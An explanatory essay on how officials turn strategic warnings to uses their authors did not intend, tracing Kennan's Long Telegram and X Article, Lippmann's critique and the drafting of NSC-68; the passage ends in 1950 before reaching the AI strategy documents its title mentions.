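# How strategic warnings are captured: the Long Telegram, NSC-68 and AI strategy documents in Washington

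## What a strategic warning is and how it can be captured

A strategic warning is a document that describes a danger to a state and recommends a response. Diplomats, military planners, scientists and, more recently, AI companies and think tanks have written them. Intelligence officers use the phrase more narrowly, for early notice that an enemy is preparing to attack. The wider sense covers any paper meant to change a government's course over years.

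The best-known American examples come from the start of the Cold War. In February 1946 George Kennan, a diplomat at the US embassy in Moscow, sent Washington the Long Telegram, an analysis of Soviet conduct and how to respond to it. In April 1950 a group led by Paul Nitze, Kennan's successor as the State Department's chief planner, finished NSC-68, a secret paper in favour of a large military build-up. Nitze's group shared much of Kennan's view of the danger, but Kennan objected to the build-up. Since about 2017 Washington has received a growing number of documents about the dangers of AI and of falling behind China in developing it. They raise a similar problem, because officials can accept an author's account of a danger and then do something the author never advised.

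### Uptake and capture

Uptake is what readers in power do with a document, whether they cite it, fund it, rewrite it or shelve it. Most research on uptake concerns social science in domestic policy, and the National Research Council reviewed it for the US government's scientific advisers in *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012). Researchers usually start from a typology by the sociologist Carol Weiss. Officials may apply a finding directly to a decision (instrumental use), absorb it into how they think about a problem (conceptual use), use it to support or attack a programme (tactical use), or use it because a rule requires them to (imposed use). Direct application seems to be rare. Programmes backed by evidence took up less than 0.2 percent of US non-military discretionary spending in fiscal 2011. The council also cautions that the categories overlap, and that officials probably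 can't separate them when they explain what they did.

Schools and clinics are only loosely comparable to settings where people read secret papers about a feared rival, but there is no obvious reason to expect frightened people to read more literally.

A strategic warning is captured when people use the alarm it raises to support a policy its author did not recommend or had ruled out. The most important cases involve escalation, a step that raises the level of arms, spending or confrontation between rivals. Often the warning also loses a hedge, or caveat, which is a statement of doubt, limit or condition that an author attaches to a claim or recommendation.

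In an invented example, a hydrologist in a foreign ministry reports that the country upstream is buying control of the river that supplies both countries. She advises the cabinet to build reservoirs and negotiate a water treaty. She writes that troops on the border would give the neighbour a pretext to close its dams, and that the buyers may be private speculators. The defence minister reads her first page aloud in cabinet, and the cabinet sends two brigades to the border.

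| Part of the comparison | The invented case |
|---|---|
| What the author diagnosed | A neighbour may be taking control of the water supply |
| What the author recommended | Reservoirs and a treaty |
| What the author ruled out | Troops on the border |
| What officials then did | Sent two brigades to the border, citing her report |

This is capture because the brigades match neither her advice nor the limit she set. If she had written nothing about troops, the case would be weaker, because officials would have had more room to choose a response. If the cabinet had built the reservoirs and also sent the brigades, the capture would be partial. If the cabinet had disbelieved her and filed the report, or had sent the brigades to stop smugglers and never mentioned the river, it would have ignored the warning without capturing it.

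The minister may also have been right, and the hydrologist wrong, about what troops would do. The comparison can show whether the policy departed from the advice, but not which was wiser. Because it concerns only that departure, it has to rest on what the author wrote at the time. Memoirs and later interviews help to explain an ambiguous sentence, but an author who has watched a policy go badly has a motive to remember having opposed it.

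The missing hedge is harder to interpret. The National Research Council quotes the political scientist William Gormley, who observes that people translate, condense and repackage research before anyone uses it. The council adds that researchers tend to speak in probabilities and are reluctant to call a question settled, while politicians want a plain lesson they can act on. A caveat can therefore be lost when a forty-page report is cut to a one-page summary, even if nobody meant to remove it, and the defence minister may never have read the page about speculators.

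### What counts as evidence of influence

Finding a mismatch takes only careful reading. Showing that officials actually used the warning is harder, and the usual evidence can mislead.

A document cannot have influenced a decision that officials took before they saw it, but a later decision may still have had other causes. A citation shows that somebody had the document, though often after they had made up their mind. Gormley judges that officials more often use research to reinforce an opinion than to form a new one. A missing citation doesn't prove much either. *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (William T. Grant Foundation, 2015) gives the example of a school district that adopts a curriculum without knowing that research supports it.

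Copied wording is better evidence, particularly when the phrase is so odd that two people are unlikely to have coined it separately. But drafts circulate inside governments, and the phrase in both texts may come from an older memorandum. Influence can also pass through shared staff, when a person who helped to write the warning goes on to draft the policy, though that person may have favoured the policy all along. Testimony can establish who read what and when, which the written record often leaves out, but participants have reputations to protect and tend to overstate the influence of documents they admired.

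A strong case combines several of these. The records would show that a named official read the warning before deciding, that the official's position then shifted, and that the policy papers repeat something found only in the warning. Few historical cases are likely to meet that standard.

A resemblance between a text and a policy is far from enough to show that the text influenced the policy. The historian of ideas Quentin Skinner proposed a demanding test for claims that one writer influenced another. The later writer must have known the earlier one's work, could not have found the ideas elsewhere, and could not have arrived at them independently. Skinner conceded that the last condition is very hard to satisfy. It is even harder to satisfy in government, because officials facing the same rival read the same cables and newspapers and have often come to share the same fears before any famous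 document arrives. In the invented case, the army might have drawn up its border plan five years before the hydrologist wrote anything.

Even then, the cabinet would have captured her report. Capture depends on how officials use a warning, and they can use one to win support for a decision they have already made. Whether the warning caused the policy is a separate and usually harder question.

### Three rival explanations

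If the mismatch is real and the officials did cite the warning, one explanation is that the author's wording invited it. An author may describe the danger in absolute terms, reduce the response to a slogan and leave the limits vague, so that readers can reasonably take the document as a call to arms. Kennan later conceded that his 1947 article on containment, the policy of resisting the spread of Soviet power without a general war, had failed to specify where the policy should apply. This explanation is stronger when readers with no stake in the outcome understood the text the same way at the time, and weaker when officials saw an explicit limit and cut it. An author who tries to avoid the problem by opening with every doubt may find no readers.

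Others think the alarm was right and the response sound. Paul Lettow, in *U.S. National Security Strategy* (2021), credits Kennan with identifying both the Soviet threat and the premises that guided American strategy for decades. He says Nitze built on those premises in NSC-68 and concentrated on the military power that containment seemed to require. If that is correct, Nitze supplied something Kennan's policy needed, and "capture" is the wrong word. Yet Lettow also describes Kennan's approach as competitive but peaceful, so it is still disputed whether a large military build-up was a means to Kennan's policy or a different policy. Evidence that the Soviet threat was real cannot settle this, because the response to a real danger can still be excessive or badly aimed. The absence of an attack does not help much either, since defenders of a build-up will credit the weapons and critics will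 reply that no attack was coming.

The remaining explanation is that documents play a minor part. Armed services, legislators, manufacturers and ambitious ministers want things before anyone writes a warning, and a shock gives them the chance to get them. Some of Lettow's material supports this view too. The Truman administration cut security spending drastically after the Second World War and then raised it steeply, partly to meet the demands of the Korean War, which began in June 1950 with a North Korean invasion that surprised the administration. NSC-68 had been finished for about two months by then. One could test the explanation by checking what the services were requesting before the document existed, and whether policy changed at all between the document and the shock. The explanation seems better at showing why spending rose than why officials chose one programme over another, and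 a paper already written when a crisis comes may influence that choice a good deal. The explanations can therefore overlap; for example, a careless text may describe a real danger and still have no effect until a war starts.

### Securitization theory

In the 1990s, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues, political scientists known as the Copenhagen School, developed a theory of how alarm turns into policy, called securitization. Stritzel (2007) quotes Buzan and Wæver's definition of securitization as a successful speech act that leads a political community to treat something as an existential threat to a thing it values, and so enables "a call for urgent and exceptional measures". A speech act is an utterance that performs an action, such as making a bet or a promise. Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) argues that when representatives of the state call a development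 a security matter, they claim a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. Wæver thought self-serving use of this right was not easy to avoid.

The founders later put more weight on the audience. Ori Wertman and Christian Kaunert's *The Audience in Securitization Theory* (2022) sets out the resulting criterion that the audience must both agree that the threat is existential and support the extraordinary measures. In the standard picture, one actor asks for both. Capture is easier to see when different actors do the asking, as when the hydrologist persuaded the cabinet about the river and the minister persuaded it about the brigades.

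Wæver also suggests why the gap is so often filled in military terms. The word "security" is still associated with defence and the state, so calling a problem a security issue implies a threat and someone to fend it off. He extends this to non-military contests, where rivals who treat an issue as a test of their survival each have reason to commit everything they can. If he is right, writing about national survival makes it easier to win support for a forceful response, whatever the paper recommends.

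This pull can be resisted. Wertman and Kaunert recount the political scientist Mark Salter's study of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme for searching large stores of data for signs of terrorism. The defence secretary, the Pentagon's research agency and a review committee all supported it, but the Senate rejected it in 2003. Governments that share an alarm can also respond differently. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China, describes similar language about existential or systemic threats but quite different responses, and traces the differences to each government's institutions. In China, for example, officials treat AI threats as challenges to social stability and national development.

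McDonald (2008) argued in *Securitization and the Construction of Security* that securitization theory is too narrow because it concentrates on the moment when a leader speaks and does little to explain why some alarms resonate and others don't. That objection favours the view that coalitions and events mostly determine which alarms resonate. Rita Floyd rejects the audience's acceptance as the test of success. She looks instead for a change of behaviour that the actor justifies by pointing to the declared threat, which is close to the evidence needed to establish capture. Securitization theorists study how people come to perceive a threat and deliberately set aside whether it is real, so their work can't help to decide whether an alarm was right.

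### Washington from 1946 to 1950

The officials who received Kennan's and Nitze's papers worked in a government that was reorganizing. In early 1946 the State Department ran diplomacy, while the Army and the Navy belonged to separate cabinet departments. A committee of officials from the three departments tried to coordinate them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had advised the president as a group since 1942, though no law had established the group.

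Congress reorganised this system in the National Security Act of 1947. The act placed the services under a secretary of defense, gave the Joint Chiefs legal standing and created the National Security Council, where the president could meet the secretaries of state and defense and a few other senior officials. The council advised the president, who made the decisions. Its small staff gave policy papers serial numbers, such as the 68 in NSC-68. President Harry Truman seldom attended before the Korean War, so a numbered paper could pass through the council well before he had committed himself to anything in it.

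In the same year, Secretary of State George Marshall set up the Policy Planning Staff, a handful of people whose job was to think beyond the daily cables, and chose Kennan to lead it. Nitze took over in January 1950. The director had access to the secretary of state and a good chance of writing the first draft of any paper that State sent to the council, though he had no troops and almost no budget.

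The Bureau of the Budget reviewed each department's spending requests for the president before they went to Congress. Truman relied on it to hold the services well below what they asked for. A planner could therefore persuade the State Department and the National Security Council of the Soviet threat and still get no money, because a build-up needed the bureau's figures, the president's approval and then a vote in Congress. Most members of Congress would never see a secret paper, so officials who wanted the money had to make the case again in public speeches and testimony, where the qualifications in the original were easy to leave out.

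When Kennan sent the Long Telegram in February 1946, the National Security Council and the Policy Planning Staff did not yet exist, and a long cable from an embassy had no settled route to the president.

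## The Long Telegram and the X Article, 1946 to 1947

### Why Washington asked

In a speech in Moscow on 9 February 1946, on the eve of elections to the Soviet parliament, Joseph Stalin said that capitalism tended to produce wars and called for a rapid expansion of Soviet industry. Kennan, who was running the US embassy between ambassadors, found nothing new in this and cabled home a short summary. Officials in Washington were more alarmed. Soviet troops were still in northern Iran, Moscow had declined to join the new World Bank, and news of Soviet atomic espionage was fresh.

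H. Freeman Matthews, a senior State Department official who knew Kennan's earlier reports, was puzzled that Kennan had so little to say. On 13 February Matthews drafted a message, which Secretary of State James Byrnes signed, telling Kennan that the department would welcome an "interpretive analysis" of what to expect from Soviet policy.

Kennan later remembered the Long Telegram as his answer to a routine Treasury question about Soviet intransigence over the World Bank, according to American Heritage's *From World War to Cold War*, which prints letters in which he looked back on the period. But the cable opens as an answer to a State Department message, which it cites by number. Kennan's biographer John Lewis Gaddis repeated the Treasury story for years, then called it an error in 2011. Kennan had nothing obvious to gain from the mistake, but it is a reason to check his recollections against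 the documents.

The department had asked only what the Soviet Union was likely to do, and Kennan added his advice on what the United States should do. Four of the five parts of his reply are about Soviet conduct, so it is not very surprising that readers valued it mainly as a diagnosis.

In 1976 the historian C. Ben Wright, in *Mr. "X" and Containment*, traced the main ideas of Kennan's diagnosis to papers he had written at the embassy in September 1944 and May 1945. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2004), Kennan's views in those years had no impact on policy. In January 1946 he was still planning to resign.

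### The five parts of the telegram

Kennan (1946) began the telegram by apologising for its length, writing that he could not compress his answer into a brief message without a "dangerous degree of over-simplification". Burton (2005), an American diplomat, counted about 5,400 words, although Kennan gave the figure as 8,000 in his memoirs.

In Part 1 Kennan set out the Soviet outlook as official propaganda presented it. In this view, the USSR lived in a "capitalist encirclement" with which it could have no permanent peace. Conflict among the capitalist states, above all between Britain and the United States, was inevitable and would lead to wars between them or an attack on the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders concluded that they should build up their own strength, exploit every difference between their rivals and fight moderate socialists abroad, whom they thought more dangerous than open reactionaries.

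In Part 2 Kennan rejected most of these premises. He wrote that peaceful and profitable coexistence between capitalist and socialist states was "entirely possible", and that talk of an attack on the USSR was nonsense now that Germany and Japan were beaten. He thought ordinary Russians were friendly to the outside world. Their rulers clung to the doctrine because they had inherited an old Russian sense of insecurity, and because they needed an enemy to justify their dictatorship. Marxism was the "fig leaf of their moral and intellectual respectability". Since their fear came from inside Russia, foreigners could do little to reassure them. Kennan also doubted that Stalin received an accurate picture of other countries.

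In Part 3, Kennan predicted what the Soviet government would do openly. He expected it to spend heavily on arms and industry and to put pressure on neighbouring areas wherever that looked promising, for the moment in northern Iran, Turkey and perhaps the Danish island of Bornholm. He thought Moscow would stay in the United Nations only as long as membership was useful.

Part 4 covers activities for which Moscow would accept no responsibility. Kennan described an inner core of foreign communists who worked as a "concealed Comintern", a reference to the international communist organisation that Stalin had dissolved in 1943. He listed groups that they might penetrate or dominate, including labour unions, youth leagues, women's organisations, liberal magazines and the Russian Orthodox Church. Through these groups Moscow would set "black against white, young against old", and encourage anyone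 with a grievance to reject compromise.

Wright thinks this list did damage. It seemed to imply that communists were behind every disturbance in the West and that any liberal organisation was ripe for manipulation. He writes that a casual reader could have concluded that coexistence was impossible, although Kennan had written the opposite. In 1944 Kennan had described Stalin as a nationalist who cared little for communist dogma. Wright thinks the description changed because Kennan was anxious to alert Washington and exaggerated.

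Kennan came to think much the same about the tone. In his memoirs, which Burton quotes, he recalled rereading the cable with "horrified amusement" and compared much of it to primers put out by alarmed congressional committees to rouse the public. This admission deserves more weight than most of what he wrote in hindsight because it counts against him.

### The alarm and the limits in Part 5

Kennan opened Part 5 by writing that the United States faced "a political force committed fanatically to the belief" that the two countries could never reach a lasting arrangement. He wrote that the Soviet leaders believed their power would be secure only if they disrupted American society, destroyed its way of life and broke its authority abroad. They controlled a great people and enormous resources, had an underground apparatus without parallel in history, and seemed unable to learn from facts. Kennan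 considered coping with them undoubtedly the greatest task American diplomacy had ever faced, and he wrote that officials should approach it as carefully as a major strategic problem in war.

A reader who stopped there could have made a good case for mobilising. But Kennan's comparison with war mentioned only "planning effort", and two sentences later he changed direction, writing that although he could not supply all the answers, he was convinced that the country could solve the problem "without recourse to any general military conflict".

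He gave four reasons for this. Unlike Hitler's Germany, the Soviet Union did not work to a fixed plan or take unnecessary risks, and it usually withdrew when it met strong resistance. It was "still by far the weaker force" compared with the West as a whole. Its system had not yet proved that it could survive a change of leader, and it had just taken on restless new territories. Its propaganda abroad was purely negative, so a constructive programme should defeat it fairly easily.

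Kennan's advice followed in five short comments:

- Officials should study the Soviet movement with the detachment of a doctor examining an unruly patient.
- The government should teach the public the facts about Russia. Kennan thought that a better-informed country would be much less prone to "hysterical anti-Sovietism".
- Americans should solve the problems of their own society, because communism was a parasite that fed "only on diseased tissue".
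- The United States should offer other nations, especially the tired and frightened ones in Europe, a more positive picture of the world it wanted.
- Americans should hold on to their own methods and ideas. The greatest danger in dealing with Soviet communism, Kennan wrote, was that "we shall allow ourselves to become like those with whom we are coping".

In the Long Telegram, Kennan proposed no weapons, troop levels, alliances or bases and gave no cost estimates, but he didn't argue against any of these either. He wrote that a general war was unnecessary, not that a military build-up would be a mistake. An official who used the telegram to support larger forces would therefore have gone beyond Kennan's advice without clearly contradicting it. His warning about becoming like the adversary might count as a limit on such a build-up, but it is hard to say what spending or which weapons it would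 rule out.

Kennan wrote that Soviet leaders were deaf to reason but "highly sensitive to logic of force", and that an adversary with enough force who showed that he was ready to use it would rarely have to. He meant this as reassurance, but it is also an argument for having enough force. Wright asks what "sufficient force" could have meant if not military force, and considers the telegram's most glaring deficiency to be its failure to define how diplomacy and military power fitted together.

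Dean Acheson, then the under secretary of state, later wrote that Kennan's recommendations were "of no help", because the government was already trying to do all of them, but that his "predictions and warnings could not have been better". Burton rightly quotes the passage as a mixed review. Although Acheson was writing in retrospect, the passage also shows how an official could keep a warning and discard the advice without intending any distortion.

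Kennan had drafted more practical advice that same winter, in an unfinished paper of ten rules for dealing with the Russians. Wright found it the clearest guide to what Kennan meant by firmness. Americans should not act chummy with Soviet officials or make "fatuous gestures of good will". They should make no request unless they were ready to show displeasure in some practical way when Moscow refused it, and they should coordinate government and private dealings with Russia. The rules concern diplomatic conduct and have no military content, and Kennan never sent them. If he had used them as Part 5, readers would have had a definite programme to accept or reject, and perhaps less room to supply their own.

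### How the telegram travelled

Matthews cabled back that the telegram was "magnificent", and Byrnes called it "a splendid analysis". Averell Harriman, who had just left the Moscow embassy, found it slow reading in places but sent a copy to the secretary of the navy, James Forrestal. Forrestal did most to spread it. He sent copies around Washington, and Wright credits him with promoting it in military circles. The State Department sent it to diplomatic missions abroad on 5 March. Matthews wrote in a letter a week later that the secretaries of state, war and the navy had read it. General George Marshall and President Truman read it too, and the White House aides Clark Clifford and George Elsey drew on it that summer for a secret report.

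A copy also reached Soviet intelligence. In September 1946 Nikolai Novikov, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, sent Moscow a long cable at his government's request, in which he accused the United States of striving for world supremacy.

Wright mentions no sign that Forrestal or the State Department cut the text before passing it on. Parts of Kennan's argument seem instead to have been lost as readers described the text to one another. Matthews reported that the highest quarters had received the text as a basic outline of future Soviet policy, which covers Kennan's forecast but not his advice. The historian Melvyn Leffler found that policymakers, officers and intelligence analysts came to see world domination as the main Soviet aim. That view fairly condenses the summary paragraph but omits the Soviet caution and weakness that Kennan described immediately afterwards.

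Later retellings follow a similar pattern. The Council on Foreign Relations' *George Kennan and the Long Telegram* quotes only the cable's passages on fanatical commitment, the logic of force and Soviet weakness. It omits all five recommendations and the sentence about avoiding general war. Some accounts instead credit the telegram with advice it doesn't contain. In its introduction to the document, Teaching American History's *The Long Telegram* laments that readers soon forgot Kennan's finer points, including his advice to choose carefully where to resist. Kennan did give that advice, but not in the telegram, where he wrote nothing about which places mattered.

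The telegram's effect on policy is harder to establish. On 28 February Byrnes said in a speech that the United States could not stand aloof if anyone used force against the purposes of the UN Charter. According to Matthews, the speech was already drafted when Byrnes read Kennan's telegram. Before the telegram circulated widely, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had also decided that cooperation with Moscow should stop short of accepting more Soviet influence in Europe and the Far East.

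A test came within days, when Soviet troops stayed in Iran past 2 March, the date by which wartime agreements required foreign troops to leave. The United States protested in a note that Kennan delivered in Moscow, and announced that it was sending the battleship *Missouri* to the eastern Mediterranean. On 25 March Kennan reported that the Soviet Union had agreed to withdraw. Wright regards this as the first success of containment and the telegram as the "intellectual rationale" for the harder line. But he also quotes Benjamin Cohen, a senior State Department adviser, who was sure that the telegram had influenced the department's thinking but thought it would be difficult to pinpoint the decisions it had affected. The Foreign Service Journal is more sceptical. By its account, Kennan supplied intellectual support for a firmness that was already developing, and American policy kept drifting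 between confrontation and collaboration for the rest of 1946.

Most likely, officials were already moving towards firmness and Kennan gave them good reasons for it. He more or less agreed. He wrote in his memoirs that the effect on Washington was "nothing less than sensational", and he credited the timing. He thought the State Department would have disapproved of the same message six months earlier and found it redundant six months later, even though the Soviet conduct it described had hardly changed.

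The record supports Kennan on this point. He had sent similar arguments from the same embassy in 1944 and 1945, to little effect. By February 1946 Stalin had given his speech, the dispute over Iran was under way and the State Department had asked for Kennan's opinion. The comparison isn't perfect, because the telegram was also better written and more alarming than the earlier papers and contained more about communist ideology. It is still good evidence that events decided whether Kennan had readers, but much weaker evidence about the conclusions those readers drew from his work.

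### From Moscow to the War College

The telegram's one clear effect was on Kennan's career. In mid-April 1946 the government appointed him deputy for foreign affairs at the new National War College in Washington, where officers and diplomats studied strategy together. Forrestal had pressed for the appointment and sometimes came to hear him lecture. Kennan spent the next year explaining the telegram to a largely military audience, although it contained no military programme.

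In a lecture on 16 September 1946, which Wright describes in detail and which was later published in *Measures Short of War*, Kennan went through the psychological, economic, political and diplomatic weapons available to the United States. He said propaganda and example could inspire hope abroad. Economic pressure would work slowly on Russia but faster on its satellites, which needed outside help. He considered solidarity with like-minded nations the most important political weapon. He thought these tools would get the country what it wanted without war, provided "we keep up at all times a preponderance of strength in the world".

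Kennan described the relationship between diplomacy and force much more clearly to students at the War College than he had in the telegram. The United States would hold its military superiority in the background and rely on other instruments. He was confident of keeping that superiority and saw no need to advertise it. But the much larger group of officials who had read the telegram had no reason to know about these remarks.

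### The X Article

In January 1947 Kennan spoke to a small private meeting at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York. A banker in the audience, R. Gordon Wasson, suggested that he write something for the council's journal, *Foreign Affairs*. Kennan had little time, so he reused a paper on the psychological background of Soviet policy that he had recently written for Forrestal. A State Department committee cleared it for publication. Kennan did not think he could write about Russia under his own name, so the journal printed it in July 1947 as the work of "X". By then he headed the Policy Planning Staff.

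*The Sources of Soviet Conduct* (Kennan, 1947) offers an analysis close to the telegram's. Kennan argued that Soviet leaders needed a hostile outside world to justify their dictatorship, and that they were in no hurry because they believed capitalism would eventually fall. He compared their power to a stream that flowed wherever nothing blocked it but would accept "unassailable barriers". Kennan concluded that American policy should rest on "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment of Russian expansive tendencies". He used the noun "containment" only twice in almost 7,000 words.

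He also wrote that the West could contain Soviet pressure by applying "counter-force at a series of constantly shifting geographical and political points", matching the shifts and manoeuvres of Soviet policy. Near the end he wrote that the United States could confidently adopt a policy of meeting the Russians with "unalterable counter-force at every point" where they began to threaten a peaceful and stable world. He didn't define counter-force in either passage.

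Kennan qualified this language, and some of the qualifications were better than anything in the telegram. He wrote that containment had nothing to do with threats, blustering or "superfluous gestures of outward 'toughness'". Governments making demands of Moscow, he advised, should stay calm and leave the Soviets a way to comply without losing too much prestige. He considered Russia still by far the weaker party, and argued that if the West could contain it for ten to fifteen years, the strain might lead to "either the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power". He thought it likely that Soviet decay was well advanced, but admitted that nobody could prove this. Much would depend on whether the United States managed its own affairs well and appeared to the world to know what it wanted.

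However, the X Article omits two of the telegram's strongest limits. It does not repeat Kennan's claim that the United States could solve the problem without a general war, or his warning against coming to resemble the adversary. Kennan himself dropped these caveats, and many more people would read the article than the telegram.

American Foreign Relations' *Containment*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that Kennan's prescription in the X Article, particularly the sentence about "every point", attracted more attention than his diagnosis. With the telegram, the diagnosis had attracted more attention. This probably changed because the article's prescription was short enough to repeat.

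### How an anonymous article became official doctrine

*Foreign Affairs* had about 19,000 subscribers, and the July issue sold normally until Arthur Krock wrote about the article in the *New York Times* on 8 July. Forrestal had shown Krock the draft, which still had Kennan's name on it. Krock didn't name Kennan, but he wrote that X's views closely resembled those in top-secret government files, and the headline on his column described the article as a guide to official thinking about Russia. The next day the *Daily Worker*, the newspaper of the American Communist Party, reported that X was a State Department official. The department offered no comment. Marshall, by then secretary of state, asked Kennan how this had happened and was apparently surprised to learn that his own department had approved publication.

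Kennan's pseudonym made the X Article look like a leak of government policy, and his new job seemed to confirm it, although pseudonyms normally separate an author's views from his employer's.

Readers also connected the X Article with a policy that Truman had already announced. On 12 March he had asked Congress for aid to Greece and Turkey, after Britain said it could no longer afford to support them. He described a contest between two ways of life, and said that American policy must be to support free peoples resisting armed minorities or outside pressure. He set no limit on how many countries might qualify. This policy became known as the Truman Doctrine. *Newsweek*'s 21 July issue presented the X Article as the reasoning behind both the Truman Doctrine and the Marshall Plan, the proposed programme of economic aid to Europe.

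Kennan finished the paper underlying the X Article in January, before the Truman Doctrine speech existed, so the chronology doesn't support a connection between them. When officials showed him a draft of the speech on 6 March, he objected to its ideological language and open-ended promise of help. Wright reports this from the recollections of Joseph Jones, who wrote the draft. Kennan favoured aid to Greece, with the military part kept small, and opposed aid to Turkey because it bordered the Soviet Union, but his protests changed nothing.

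But Kennan sent the final text of his article to *Foreign Affairs* on 11 April, a month after Truman had spoken, without changing the passages on counter-force. He knew by then how sweeping the president's promise was, and he had told students at the War College in March not to treat Greece and Turkey as a precedent. Saying so in the article would have made it much harder to read "every point" as support for the speech. Perhaps he did not expect anyone to connect an anonymous essay with Truman's policy or to discover its author.

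### Lippmann's objection

The most important criticism came from Walter Lippmann, one of the country's best-known newspaper columnists. Beginning on 2 September 1947, he wrote fourteen columns about the X Article in the *New York Herald Tribune*, then published them as a book, *The Cold War*. Lippmann called the policy a "strategic monstrosity" and, in Wright's summary, feared that it would tie the country indefinitely to "military holding actions around the Soviet periphery".

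Lippmann argued that if counter-force had to correspond to Soviet manoeuvres, as Kennan had written, Moscow would choose the time and place of every encounter. The United States would have surrendered the strategic initiative to a rival that Kennan himself considered weaker. The policy would also require money and troops to be ready in advance wherever the next pressure came, and Lippmann did not see how Congress could supply them without giving up its control over both.

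Lippmann also thought containment was a "misuse of American power". The country's strengths were in industry, the air and the sea, but holding a line around the edge of Europe and Asia would take patient ground forces close to the Soviet army and far from America. Since the United States could not provide enough soldiers, it would have to rely on local clients, whom he described as "disorganized, disunited, feeble or disorderly nations, tribes and factions". It would have to prop them up or abandon them, and either way it would neglect its natural allies in western Europe.

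Lippmann also criticized X for expecting Soviet power to decay in ten to fifteen years. He thought a sound policy should prepare for the worst outcome that was reasonably probable, whereas X was planning for one of the best. He also rejected the idea that deep hostility made a settlement impossible, because much of diplomacy is negotiating with hostile governments. He wanted the United States to seek a settlement under which the Soviet, American and British armies would withdraw from the middle of Europe. In his view, the Red Army's presence there was the real problem, and containment offered no way to remove it.

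Lippmann's one clear factual mistake was to treat the article as the source of the Truman Doctrine, which he opposed. He therefore held Kennan responsible for a speech that Kennan had tried to soften. His opposition to the doctrine may also have inclined him to read the article harshly.

Lippmann was mostly right about the X Article's wording. His claim that the policy gave up the initiative follows almost directly from the passage on shifting points, where Soviet policy determines where counter-force goes. Kennan ranked no region above another, and "every point" leaves no obvious room for a ranking. He did not say what the policy would cost or who would do the resisting. Readers had to guess what counter-force consisted of, and in 1947, with Greek government troops using American aid to fight communist guerrillas, it was reasonable to guess that it was military.

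The case for calling the policy purely military is weaker. Kennan wrote of political as well as geographical points, wanted American policies to be as "variegated and resourceful" as the Soviet ones, and gave more space to the example the United States set at home than to counter-force. "Indefinitely" is also a little strong, since Kennan supposed a period of ten to fifteen years, though he also wrote that the Russians looked forward to a duel of infinite duration. Lippmann may have given these passages too little weight, but it is not clear that they limit the sentences he attacked. A government could follow all of Kennan's advice about tone, patience and domestic example and still station troops at every threatened point.

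Lippmann's reading is some evidence that Kennan's own wording invited the use others made of it. Lippmann had no army to enlarge or budget to defend, and the prospect of military commitments everywhere alarmed him, yet he found them in the X Article within two months of its publication. Kennan later maintained that he had meant something else, but as a serving official he did not answer Lippmann in public. Meanwhile, most people who knew the word containment took it to be another name for the Truman Doctrine.

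## How NSC-68 was written and approved, 1949 to 1950

### A shrinking military budget

Lippmann had warned in 1947 that containment would need money and troops ready in advance. For the next two years Truman declined to provide much of either. He capped the military budget for fiscal 1950, which began in July 1949, at $15 billion.

Officials who wanted a larger military budget had already tried to use a strategy paper to get one. In November 1948 Truman approved NSC 20/4, a policy statement on the Soviet Union that came largely from Kennan's Policy Planning Staff. One clause called for a level of military readiness that the country could maintain for as long as necessary. About a week later Secretary of Defense Forrestal relied partly on that clause when he asked for $16.9 billion, according to Nitze and Drew's *NSC-68* (1994), a collection of the main documents with two lectures by Nitze.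 Truman, who had talked that autumn of cutting the budget to between $5 billion and $7 billion, was not persuaded.

In the summer of 1949 Frank Pace, the director of the Bureau of the Budget, proposed reducing the military budget for fiscal 1951 from $15 billion to $13 billion. On 23 September Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. A week later he approved a National Security Council study of the cuts. Neither the Soviet test nor the communist victory in China, which became official on 1 October, prevented the cuts, and the budget Truman sent to Congress in January contained nearly all of them.

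The political scientist Benjamin Fordham disputes the common view that the events of autumn 1949 were the reason for NSC-68. The historian Samuel Wells had written that they struck the United States "like a series of hammer blows". In *Domestic Politics, International Pressure, and Policy Change*, Fordham (1997) argues that officials had for at least a year expected the Chinese government to collapse, and that they largely discounted the Soviet test. A secret State Department review that October found no sign that the bomb had changed Soviet policy, and somebody underlined the passage in red in Truman's copy. Edwin Nourse, the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, told the National Security Council that large deficits were "no less a risk than our diplomatic or military risks".

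The officials who wanted more money had reached that view earlier. Nitze traced his concern to the spring of 1949, when he worked with European planners who estimated that stopping a Soviet attack at the Rhine would cost $45 billion. He feared that Congress would give only $1 billion.

### The directive and the drafting group

As a direct result of the Soviet test, Truman had to decide whether to develop a hydrogen bomb. On 31 January 1950 he ordered work to go ahead and told the secretaries of state and defense to re-examine the country's objectives in peace and war. He asked them to consider the atomic bombs that the Soviet Union probably had and the hydrogen bombs it might build, but not how much to spend.

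This directive in effect cancelled a broader strategic study that the National Security Council had ordered on 5 January, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*. A group of ten officials from the State and Defense departments took over the job, though the Policy Planning Staff, now under Nitze, did most of the work.

Nitze moved quickly, according to the chapter *NSC-68* in his biography, *America's Cold Warrior*. On 2 February he told his staff that there were more and more signs of "toughness on the part of the Kremlin", though the biography adds that it is not entirely clear what those signs were. A week after the directive he circulated a study arguing that Soviet leaders had grown confident and were more willing to take risks, including using force in local areas. He did not think they were planning a surprise attack, but he feared a general war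 that began through miscalculation.

On 27 February the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, one of several outside consultants, read drafts of the first eight sections. The State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the State–Defense Policy Review Group* (1950) shows that he began by asking Nitze whether he had correctly understood the conclusion to be that there was "no honest escape from an increased effort". The main recommendation was therefore recognisable less than four weeks after Truman asked for the study.

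By Nitze's account, the armed services had not been pushing for anything so large. In a 1993 lecture, printed in Nitze and Drew, he recalled that senior officers initially wanted a few more air groups, a couple of divisions and a few more ships. An increase of more than $5 billion was "beyond their imaginations". Major General Truman Landon, who represented the Joint Chiefs, accepted only after long discussion that the group was reassessing the whole policy. Nitze had reason to exaggerate his own part, and the officers had been told for months to keep their requests small. But if he was roughly right, the programme came from State Department planners rather than from existing military plans.

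### Keeping the draft from Louis Johnson

Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson was the obvious opponent of the study, having promised Truman to hold the military budget to about $13 billion. He ordered that all contact between the services and the State Department go through his office, and he appointed a retired general, James Burns, to handle it. Nitze recalled that Johnson saw the study as a conspiracy between the State Department and the services to break his ceiling, and Johnson was arguably right.

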